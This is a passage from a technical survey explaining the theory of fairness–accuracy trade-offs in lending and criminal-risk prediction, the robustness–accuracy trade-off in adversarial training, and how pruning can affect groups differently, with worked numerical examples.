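Suppose there are 100 applicants in each group. In group 1, 60 have a repayment probability of 0.8 and 40 have 0.3. In group 0, 30 have 0.8 and 70 have 0.3. On average, 60 people in group 1 and 45 in group 0 would repay.

The most accurate rule approves everyone at 0.8 and rejects everyone at 0.3. It classifies 76 people correctly in group 1 and 73 in group 0, for an overall accuracy of 74.5%. It approves 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 0, and the true positive rates are 48/60 = 80% and 24/45 = 53.3%, respectively. The lender can close either gap by approving more of group 0 or rejecting more of group 1. In the table, a negative gap favors group 0.

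| Rule | Approved in group 1 | Approved in group 0 | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 60 | 30 | 74.5% | 30 points | 26.7 points |
| Parity, approving more of group 0 | 60 | 60 | 68.5% | 0 | 6.7 |
| Parity, rejecting more of group 1 | 30 | 30 | 65.5% | 0 | −13.3 |
| Equal opportunity, rejecting more of group 1 | 40 | 30 | 68.5% | 10 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity, approving more of group 0 | 60 | 70 | 66.5% | −10 | 0 |

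Approving someone with a 0.3 probability of repaying reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.4, because the lender is right 30% of the time instead of 70%. Rejecting someone with a 0.8 probability reduces it by 0.6. Either change moves the parity gap by one point, so approving 30 more people in group 0 loses less accuracy in reaching parity.

For equal opportunity, the order reverses. Approving someone in group 0 with a 0.3 chance of repaying adds only 0.3 to the approved share of the group's 45 expected repayers, which raises its true positive rate by 0.67 points. Rejecting someone in group 1 with a 0.8 chance of repaying lowers that group's rate by 1.33 points. For each point the gap narrows, the first change loses 0.6 correct decisions and the second loses 0.45. The most accurate way to equalize opportunity is therefore to reject 20 more people in group 1, which helps nobody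 in group 0.

The formulas give the same answers. With t = 0.2, the parity thresholds are 0.7 and 0.3, and with t = 0.225, the equal opportunity thresholds are 0.8 and 0.33. In each case, one threshold equals a probability that many applicants share, so the lender has to choose among those applicants by lottery. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) shows that the best rule may need such lotteries when many people have the same probability, but not when probabilities vary smoothly.

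Equalized odds, which requires both error rates to match across groups, lowers accuracy slightly more. The most accurate rule that satisfies it rejects about 16 more people in group 1 and approves about 9 more in group 0, which gives an accuracy of 68.1%.

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on whether the lender knows an applicant's group. If it can't see or infer the group, it has to treat everyone at 0.8 alike and everyone at 0.3 alike. It can then close either gap only by giving both kinds of applicant the same chance of approval. The best such rule approves everybody and has an accuracy of 52.5%, a loss of 22 points, compared with 6 when the lender knows the group.

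Better prediction can increase the accuracy lost by enforcing parity. Hardt and colleagues objected that even a perfect predictor would have a parity gap. In this example, the gap would be 15 points, and closing it would reduce accuracy by 7.5 points, compared with 6 for the lender with imperfect information.

### Conflicts among fairness criteria

Two well-known impossibility results concern a different conflict, between measures of fairness. Both came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with a high-risk rating were equally likely to reoffend.

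Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows how both claims can be true. Let b be the base rate, the share of a group with a positive outcome (here, reoffending). Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of positive predictions that turn out to be correct. For any yes-or-no prediction,

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate.

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different base rates, they can't also have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, unless the predictions are perfect or never catch a positive case. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. If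 a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty, people who never reoffend will receive heavier penalties on average in the group with the higher false positive rate.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider scores instead of yes-or-no predictions. They state three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in either group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30% have a positive outcome.
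- Balance for the positive class: people with positive outcomes have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people with negative outcomes have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The reason is short. Let y be the average score of people with positive outcomes and x that of people with negative outcomes. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so by + (1 − b)x = b, or

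b(1 − y) = (1 − b)x.

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If x is above zero, only one value of b satisfies the equation. Two groups with different base rates can therefore both satisfy it only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

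The loan example shows the conflict. Its scores are calibrated by construction, but good borrowers have an average score of 0.70 in group 1 and 0.57 in group 0. Defaulters average 0.45 and 0.35, respectively.

Neither theorem shows that fairness reduces accuracy, because none of the conditions requires predictions to be accurate or inaccurate. Perfect accuracy would remove the conflict between the fairness conditions. When base rates are equal, a lender could satisfy all of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions by giving everybody the same score, but that score would be useless for choosing borrowers. Conflicts between fairness criteria can still interact with conflicts between fairness and accuracy. *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* (Chai, 2026) studies how accuracy affects the compatibility of different fairness criteria.

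Group thresholds also conflict with the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. In the loan example, the most accurate way to reach parity gives an applicant at 0.3 a three-in-seven chance of approval in group 0 and no chance in group 1. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to reconcile this principle with group criteria.

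### Accuracy judged against unbiased data

The calculations so far take the recorded data at face value, and several researchers argue that the conflict comes from doing so. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) attribute the loss of accuracy under equal opportunity to features that separate qualified from unqualified people less well in one group than in the other.

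In their example, the only feature is an exam score, and half of each group is qualified. Unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the unprivileged group. Qualified people average 4 in both, and the standard deviation is always 1. The most accurate cutoffs lie halfway between the averages, at 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the unprivileged group. At these cutoffs, 97.7% of qualified people in the privileged group pass, compared with 93.3% in the unprivileged group. Lowering the unprivileged group's cutoff to 2 equalizes these rates but admits more unqualified people, so accuracy in that group falls from 93.3% to 90.9%. Fairness reduces accuracy here even though the base rates are equal, a case in which Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions are compatible.

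Dutta and colleagues then prove that "ideal" data always exist for which the fair rule is also the most accurate. In the example, if unqualified people in the unprivileged group averaged 0 instead of 1, the cutoff of 2 would be the most accurate, at 97.7%.

This theorem is no evidence that the real data are biased, because ideal data exist whenever one group is harder to classify, whatever the cause. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal data also aren't unique. Their model assumes that the labels are correct and only the features are distorted. On that assumption, the fair cutoff correctly classifies 90.9% of the real people in the group, while the 97.7% figure applies to people with scores that nobody has observed.

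A more practical result in the same paper is that collecting a new feature makes a group easier to classify if and only if the feature carries information about the outcome that the existing features lack. Dutta and colleagues add a second score on which unqualified people in the unprivileged group average 1 and qualified people average 2. Accuracy in that group rises from 90.9% to 92.7%, while the true positive rates remain equal.

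The argument that the trade-off is false is stronger when the labels are wrong, because measured accuracy then counts some correct decisions as mistakes. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a US health care algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average than white patients at the same risk level. A model that predicted those costs perfectly would still misjudge who needed care.

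Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a fairness constraint can raise accuracy on the true labels when the training data are biased. In one of their models, labelers mark a random share of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative. Suppose the best rule approves some people in this group, and two thirds of them are truly positive. If labelers get 40% of the positives wrong, only 40% of those people will appear positive, and a model trained for accuracy will reject the whole group. An equal opportunity constraint prevents this, unless the model also rejects every positive case in the other group. The best rule still meets the constraint, because mislabeling positives at random doesn't change the share it approves among those still labeled positive.

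The proof requires the best rule to approve the same share of both groups and to have the same error rate in both, which makes the true base rates equal. The labels must not be too noisy, and the other group must be large enough. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other populations and types of model, but still requires the most accurate rule on the true data to be fair. Both papers therefore assume that fairness does not reduce accuracy on the true data, and prove that a fairness constraint can help a model recover the best rule from biased records.

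*ABCFair* (2024) trained models on the biased labels of a school performance dataset that also has unbiased labels, then tested them on both sets. Fairness reduced accuracy on the biased labels but increased it on the unbiased ones. The methods that seemed to offer the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. The reversal can therefore happen in real data, though one dataset can't show how often.

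### What the argument assumes about the truth

The assumption of random mislabeling is partly testable. In the loan example, suppose random mislabeling explains why the recorded repayment rate is 45% in group 0 but 60% in group 1. If a share v of group 0's good borrowers are recorded as defaulters, every recorded repayment probability in the group equals the true probability multiplied by 1 − v. For the true rate to be 60%, v would have to be 25%. But applicants with a recorded probability of 0.8 would then have a true probability of 0.8/0.75 = 1.07, which is impossible.

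The highest possible v is 20%. The applicants recorded at 0.3 would then have a true probability of 0.375, so rejecting them would still be more accurate. Parity would lower accuracy by 3.75 points instead of 6. Random mislabeling could therefore reduce the accuracy loss in this example but not eliminate it.

Mislabeling that isn't random could eliminate the accuracy cost of fairness. If labelers made most of their mistakes on the applicants with a recorded probability of 0.3, the true probability for those applicants might exceed 1/2, and approving them all would raise accuracy. An analyst can't tell from the records alone whether this has happened. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) proposes reweighting the training examples so that a model learns as if from the true labels, but this method requires an assumption about how the bias arose. *Fairness On The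 Ground* (2021) points out that without a measurable ground truth, such corrections depend on assumptions about each group that may be false.

Favier and colleagues make these assumptions explicit. An analyst has to specify what the "fair world" looks like and how bias distorted it. The fair world may be one in which both groups have the same rate of positive outcomes, or one in which people with the same features have the same chance of a positive outcome, whatever their group. Bias may change the labels or who appears in the data. Favier and colleagues work out what each combination implies for the recorded data, so an analyst can rule some out, as in the loan example. They also find cases in which minimizing a fairness measure on biased data doesn't lead to the fairest result.

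Biased labels distort fairness measures as well as accuracy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) relabeled some of a disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative and found that models trained on the altered data had a much lower true positive rate for that group. Relabeling affected fairness considerably more than removing members of the group from the training data did.

When the test labels are also biased, the performance gap between groups may appear to shrink when it is actually growing. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studied models that outline regions of an image, using a dataset of faces with deliberately corrupted labels. As corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the gap fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against clean labels.

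Missing outcomes cause a related problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when lenders guess the unknown outcomes of rejected applicants, the measured true positive rate equals the real one multiplied by a factor κ, the true number of positives divided by the recorded number. Suppose that 60 people in a group would repay and the lender approves 48 of them, but it records only 50 people in the group as good borrowers. The real rate is 80%, while the measured rate is 48/50 = 96%. Since κ can differ between groups, groups with equal measured rates may have unequal real ones.

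### The frontier for other benefits and harms

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) extends the theory to the broader objectives that Gupta and colleagues used: the decision-maker's utility and the average benefit to each group. The fairness score can be any single number calculated from the group averages, which allows for egalitarian and Rawlsian standards.

They prove that every undominated rule still applies a threshold to p in each group. This holds for every method of building the rule, whether developers change the data, the training or the decisions of a finished model (postprocessing). But some thresholds may be upper limits, in which case the group members with the *lowest* probabilities receive the positive decisions.

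One of their examples uses values that would suit a medical treatment that does a sick patient 1 unit of good and a healthy one 1 unit of harm. The provider gains 1 unit from treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one, so without a fairness limit it treats everyone with at least a one-in-three chance of being sick. As the limit on the difference in average benefit becomes stricter, the provider's best option is to treat more people in the better-off group who are probably healthy, which lowers that group's average. When the limit reaches about 0.18, the provider treats the whole group. To narrow the difference further, the provider loses least if it stops treating the members who are most likely to be sick, since they benefit most.

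Almost no hospital could defend this rule, although no other rule dominates it on the two chosen objectives. Upper thresholds like this one can arise when a positive decision helps people at some probabilities and harms people at others. They don't arise for the ordinary demographic parity gap, where approval always counts as a benefit.

Wilms and Heitz also compared their frontier with the models that Liu and Vicente's training method produces on Adult, a US census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They fitted a simple model to 5,000 people, then tried 10,000 pairs of group thresholds on another 40,222. The best pairs dominated Liu and Vicente's models. Liu and Vicente's method had no access to the protected attribute, but this can't explain the whole difference, because even their most accurate model was worse, and the ideal threshold is the same for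 both groups when accuracy is the only goal. When the method reduced the parity gap to 5 points, it roughly approximated separate group thresholds, presumably by inferring group membership from other features. Leaving the attribute out of a model therefore doesn't guarantee that both groups face the same threshold.

The theorem allows only one fairness score at a time, so it doesn't cover equalized odds. Zeng and colleagues give a separate result for that case.

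### From a population to a dataset

Theory explains why a fairness constraint can reduce accuracy, but the size of the reduction depends on probabilities that no dataset records. A lender's files show whether a borrower repaid, but not the borrower's chance of repaying. Raising the 30% chance of repayment in the loan example to 45% would not change the most accurate rule or the 30-point parity gap, but closing the gap would lower accuracy by 1.5 points instead of 6.

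Wilms and Heitz point out that locating the frontier requires only the distribution of probabilities within each group, not a good prediction for every individual. Analysts must still estimate that distribution from a limited number of outcomes. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) does so using predicted probabilities and group labels. Thresholds that close a gap exactly in one sample will usually leave some gap in the next.

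The theoretical frontier also doesn't show how far a trained model is from it. In the loan example, a model with 66% accuracy and a parity gap of 20 points could be improved until it had no gap and 2.5 points more accuracy. Both measures can therefore improve in an experiment even when there is a real trade-off at the frontier. When accuracy falls in an experiment, the reason may be that the fairness method was poor and a better one would have reduced accuracy less.

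## Theory of what robustness and compression cost

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Some theorists attribute the drop to the problem itself, and others to the way developers train models. They disagree mainly about whether an accurate and robust classifier exists for real data, and whether anyone could learn it from a realistic number of examples. The theory of compression covered here is narrower, and explains why removing weights may harm some groups more than others.

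### A problem in which robustness lowers accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a prediction problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Positive and negative cases are equally common. One feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability p. Each of the d other features is random, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η for positive cases and −η for negative ones, where η is small. In lending, the first feature might be a verified credit history and the others thousands of details that applicants report themselves.

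Suppose p is 95%, η is 0.03 and there are 10,000 weak features. The sign of a single weak feature is right 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01, so the average typically lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, subtracting 0.06 from each weak feature of a positive case makes those features look exactly like a negative case's. The sign of their average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't turn the reliable feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy, both clean and robust.

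For any classifier, and any attacker who can change each feature by at least 2η, Tsipras and colleagues prove that

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × (1 − clean accuracy).

With p at 95%, the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

This happens because the classifier can't distinguish attacked cases from unaltered ones. In 100 unaltered cases, the reliable feature is wrong in about five, and the weak features contradict it. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes only one mistake, so it must follow the weak features in at least four of those five cases. After the attack, the weak features point to the wrong label in every case, while the reliable feature is still right in 95. If the classifier still follows the weak features at least 80% of the time when the two disagree, it gets at most 19 of those 95 cases right. In the other five, the reliable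 feature and the weak features all point to the wrong label. The classifier could get these right only by predicting the opposite of what all the features indicate. It would then do the same in unaltered cases, which would sharply lower its accuracy on them.

Each point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points, so the limit is 76% at 96% clean accuracy and 38% at 98%. More training data would not raise the limit, because it applies even when the distribution is known exactly.

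The attacker's limit matters, however. If the attacker could change each feature by only 0.01, the average of the weak features would still lie two standard deviations on the correct side. A classifier using this average would have 99.9% clean accuracy and 97.7% robust accuracy, both higher than the reliable feature provides.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training assigned weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training assigned no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. This suggests that real images contain weak, easily altered features, but not that accurate classification depends on them. The construction remains a standard example, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, uses a version of it to introduce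 the trade-off.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the mistakes that a model makes under attack into two kinds:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Robust error is one minus robust accuracy. Natural error is the share of cases that the model gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across its decision boundary. In the example above, the reliable feature has a natural error of 5% and no boundary error. The average of the weak features has a natural error of about 0.1% and a boundary error of nearly 100%.

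The equation holds for every classifier, so it doesn't by itself imply a trade-off. A better model could reduce both kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this is impossible. A single feature runs from 0 to 1, and the true label alternates between negative and positive in strips of width ε, the distance an attacker can move a case. The most accurate classifier follows the strips and makes no natural errors, but an attacker can push every case into a neighboring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is also 50%, the lowest possible.

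Neither kind of error can be minimized directly with the usual training methods, because an error count jumps when a prediction flips and is otherwise flat. Zhang and colleagues replace each count with a smooth loss. Their method, TRADES, minimizes the average of

L(f(x), y) + β × max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)).

f(x) is the model's prediction for an input x, y is the true label, and x′ is any version of x that the attacker could produce. The first term penalizes wrong predictions on unaltered inputs, and the second penalizes predictions that change under attack, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much the second term counts. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues has no such weight, because it compares the prediction for the altered input directly with the true label.

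Raising β from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same change raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The effect of a given β therefore depends on the dataset. The TRADES objective is a weighted sum, so it has the usual weaknesses of weighted sums. The models it produces show what one training method achieved rather than the best attainable trade-off.

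### Whether real classes are far enough apart

In both constructed examples, the attacker can make a case look much like a member of the other class. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that attackers can't do this to real images within the usual limits. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels were 0.212 apart, while the usual limit on an attack is 0.031, so an altered training image is at least 0.181 from every training image of another class. The classes in three other image datasets were also well separated, except for a few very noisy images and some duplicates with conflicting labels.

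Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart and the attacker can move an input by less than r. The classifier picks the class nearest to the input, and an input that has moved by less than r is still closer to its own class than to any other. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic" to image classification and comes from current training methods.

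The proof is sound, but it requires the distance to every image that could belong to a class, and the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect high accuracy and robustness to be possible on the existing test sets, but extend that conclusion to all images only on the assumption that the datasets are representative. The weak-feature problem shows how misleading a sample can be. If 50,000 examples are drawn from it with the numbers used above, any two will almost certainly differ by more than 2 on at least one feature, whatever their classes, because there are thousands of features. The attacker can change each feature by only 0.06, so the sample would easily pass the separation test, yet no classifier could exceed the bound on new cases.

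*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) also notes that the most accurate classifier and the most robust one coincide when classes are separated, but calls separation a very strong assumption. It adds that raising the attack limit slightly can greatly change which classifier is most robust.

Human vision is better evidence that accuracy and robustness are compatible. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that researchers usually limit attacks to changes that people can't see, so a person who labels the images correctly is both an accurate and a robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that models are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a robust model could match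 human accuracy but might still be less accurate than the best ordinary model.

Yang and colleagues also found direct evidence of a training problem. A network they trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 withstood attacks on about 93% of its training images but only 44% of the test images. The network could represent a robust rule for its training images, but the rule didn't generalize. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorization. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with a β of 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both improved, at least part of the original loss of accuracy was avoidable.

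### How limited data can create a trade-off

Raghunathan and colleagues study a case where accuracy and robustness would not conflict if data were unlimited. They assume that the true rule is linear and noise-free, that the model can represent it, and that no permitted change to an input alters the right answer. With limited data, training on correctly labeled altered examples can still make predictions on ordinary inputs worse.

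A small version of their example shows why. Suppose the right answer is always x₁ + x₃, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the answer 1. Many linear rules fit this example, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which has weights 0, 0 and 1. Now add an altered version of the example, (1, 1, 0), whose answer is also 1. The weights on x₁ and x₂ must now add up to 1, so the learner sets both to 0.5. Their true values are 1 and 0, so the weight on x₁ has moved closer to its true value and the weight on x₂ has moved further away.

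Which change matters more depends on the population. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and have mean zero, with variances of 1 and 9, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5. The altered example was correct, but it did not determine how to weight x₁ and x₂, and the preference for small weights led to a poor solution.

Unlabeled examples can help because they show how much each feature varies. In **robust self-training**, a developer trains an ordinary model, uses it to label extra inputs, and then trains a second model to match those labels and keep its predictions stable under attack. In the example, the unlabeled inputs show that errors on x₂ greatly increase the average squared error, so training gives the second model weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Its average squared error is 0.1, much lower than that of either earlier model. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that with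 unlimited unlabeled inputs in this linear setting, robust self-training never has a higher error on ordinary inputs than the model that supplied the labels, and that attacks don't increase its error.

The proof doesn't cover neural networks, where the method reduced the loss of accuracy but didn't eliminate it. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues added 500,000 unlabeled images:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
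|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabeled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabeled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The unlabeled images also helped the ordinary model, so a fair comparison requires models with the same data. Compared this way, the difference in clean accuracy shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6. Limited data therefore explain part of the loss, but the experiment does not show whether more data would remove the rest.

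Two experiments found that the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy changes with the number of labeled examples, but in opposite directions. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when examples were scarce and lowered it when they were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the loss of clean accuracy shrank as the dataset grew. They also describe concurrent theoretical work by Min and colleagues, in which the loss first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero if the attacker is weak. The two experiments may therefore have covered different parts of the same curve. If the attacker is strong enough to change the right answer, the loss remains even with unlimited data.

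### Later results on learning and overlap

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, show that a robust classifier can exist but be practically impossible to learn. For a training set of 50,000 examples, their construction uses 23 features. Twenty-two are +1 or −1 at random, which gives about 4.2 million combinations, and an arbitrary table assigns each one a label. The last feature is tiny, and its sign always matches the label.

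A learner that uses the sign of the tiny feature has perfect clean accuracy, but an attacker can erase that feature. A classifier built from the whole table would be perfectly accurate and robust, but the training set covers at most 1.2% of the table, and the learner can only guess the rest. Averaged over all possible tables, the learner's robust accuracy is below 51%. The classes in this problem are well separated, so the separation that Yang and colleagues observed would not guarantee that anyone could learn a robust classifier, even if it held for every possible image.

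An arbitrary table is a worst case, because real images have regularities that let a model generalize. But Prach and Lampert found the same tendency in milder form on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where more training data reliably improved robust performance. The distance between classes also affects how many examples a model needs to learn to be robust. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers classes that a flat boundary can separate. If the classes are only just far enough apart for robustness, the number of examples needed to learn a robust classifier can grow with the number of features, even where an accurate one is easier to learn. A wider separation removes this dependence.

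In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compare the decision boundary of the best robust classifier with that of the most accurate one when classes overlap. They place no restriction on the shape of either boundary. The distance between the two is at most proportional to the attack limit ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. Both results require that the balance of positive and negative cases changes steadily across the boundary.

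These results limit distance rather than lost accuracy, but cases near the most accurate boundary are almost equally likely to be positive or negative, so a small shift in the boundary should reduce accuracy only slightly. Morris and colleagues contrast their result with the bound of Tsipras and colleagues, which they describe as applying to linear classifiers, although it covers all classifiers. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues describe what happens as the attack limit shrinks toward zero in a fixed problem, while the bound of Tsipras and colleagues requires an attack large enough to overwhelm the weak features.

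Morris and colleagues also extend their result to finite datasets, but their guarantee requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features and an ε of 0.1, it requires on the order of 10¹⁵ examples or more, so it has no practical use for images.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers on classes whose features follow overlapping bell curves. It proves that adversarial training leaves a fixed loss of clean accuracy even with unlimited data, except in a special case. Whether a trade-off exists thus depends on the overlap between classes, the attack limit and the amount of data, and no theorem establishes these conditions for real images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the trade-off as still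 hard to handle in practice.

### How pruning can affect groups differently

Pruning changes a trained model's weights, and the same change can affect the model's loss differently for different groups. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derive an upper bound on how much a group's average loss can rise:

extra loss ≤ g × s + ½ × h × s².

The size of the weight change, s, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, removing 100 weights of size 0.02 gives s = √(100 × 0.02²) = 0.2. The gradient norm, g, measures how steeply the group's loss changes as the weights start to move. The largest curvature, h, measures how quickly that slope can increase. The full bound also has a remainder on the order of s³, which is negligible only for small changes.

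Training normally stops near a point where the slope of the overall loss is zero, but the slopes for individual groups needn't be zero. With two groups, they point in opposite directions and cancel when weighted by group size. If the majority makes up 80% of the data and the minority 20%, the minority's gradient norm must be four times as large. The curvatures in this illustration are invented:

| | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) |
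|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, g | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Largest curvature, h | 2 | 6 |
| Bound when s = 0.2 | 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06 | 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20 |
| Bound when s = 0.4 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.16 + 0.48 = 0.64 |

Removing four times as many weights of the same size doubles s and roughly triples both groups' bounds, so the difference between the bounds grows from 0.14 to 0.44.

Tran and colleagues also give a reason to expect larger curvature for a group the model handles poorly. For a binary classifier, their upper bound on the curvature grows with the model's errors and uncertainty. The uncertainty term is q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability of a positive outcome. It is 0.25 when q is 50% and about 0.05 when q is 95%. A group with many uncertain or wrong predictions can therefore have a higher bound even if the group isn't small.

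A higher upper bound for the minority doesn't prove that pruning harms it more. Each group's bound is calculated for the direction of change that is worst for that group, and the two groups' slopes point in opposite directions. Suppose that pruning with s = 0.2 moves the weights in the direction that lowers the minority's loss fastest, and that the curvature in this direction is 1 for both groups. The minority's loss then falls by 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06, while the majority's rises by 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. Both changes are within the bounds in the table, even though pruning harms only the majority.

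An overall average can hide the effects of pruning. In this example, the two groups' initial slopes cancel in the average, so the overall loss rises by only 0.02 while one group's loss rises and the other's falls, each by more than that.

A change in loss may not change any predictions. With the usual logarithmic loss, an increase of 0.2 lowers a 90% probability for the correct answer to about 74%, which leaves the prediction right, but it lowers a 55% probability to 45%, which makes the prediction wrong. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on how many of a group's cases were already close to the decision threshold.

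The proof does not assume that the changed weights become zero, so the bound also applies to the rounding in quantization. If 45,000 weights each move by at most 0.004, as in the loan model described earlier, s is at most about 0.85. Tiny changes to many weights can add up to a large s, and the remainder may then matter. The remainder may also matter in heavy pruning, where developers most need a prediction of the damage.

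The bound suggests that developers could protect groups by equalizing the groups' gradient norms and curvatures during training. Calculating these at every step takes a lot of computation, so Tran and colleagues propose a simpler constraint that equalizes the groups' average losses. They justify it with their experiments, in which groups with similar losses tended to have similar gradient norms and curvatures, but this pattern does not follow from the theorem.

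## Estimating the best possible trade-off from finite data

An analyst with a few thousand records has to estimate the frontier, because the records contain outcomes rather than the true probabilities that the theory takes as known. The four approaches below estimate the frontier or test claims about it. They differ in their assumptions about the data and in the rules they allow.

### The target and why a measured curve can miss it

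Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, define the target as a curve:

τ(ψ) = the smallest fairness gap of any model in class H with an accuracy of at least ψ.

The gap and the accuracy are both values for the whole population, not for a sample. The class H might be all neural networks of a certain design. The curve never falls as ψ rises, because a stricter accuracy requirement leaves fewer models to choose from. In the earlier example with 200 loan applicants, if H contains every rule that may use group membership, the smallest parity gap is zero at any accuracy up to 68.5% and 30 points at 74.5%, the highest accuracy possible. If the rules can't use group membership, a gap of zero is possible only up to 52.5% accuracy.

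A measured trade-off curve can differ from the best possible one because of sampling error. Taufiq and colleagues trained a model on the COMPAS data, randomly split 2,000 held-out cases into two sets, and plotted a curve for each. For accuracies between 62% and 66%, one curve showed a larger fairness gap than the other, although both came from the same model.

Poor optimization can also make the curve worse. Taufiq and colleagues trained two models of the same design, one for up to 1,000 passes through the data and the other for 20. The second model's curve was worse by more than sampling error could explain.

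The third reason is that developers train on smooth substitutes for the real measures. A smooth loss replaces the error count, and the gap in average predicted probability often replaces the gap in approval rates. Suppose everyone in group A has a predicted probability of 0.6, while half of group B has 0.9 and the other half has 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, so the gap in averages is zero. But with a threshold of 0.5, the model approves all of group A and half of group B, a gap of 50 percentage points.

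### One network for all penalty weights

The usual way to draw a trade-off curve is to train many models, each with a different penalty weight λ in

loss = prediction loss + λ × stand-in for the fairness gap.

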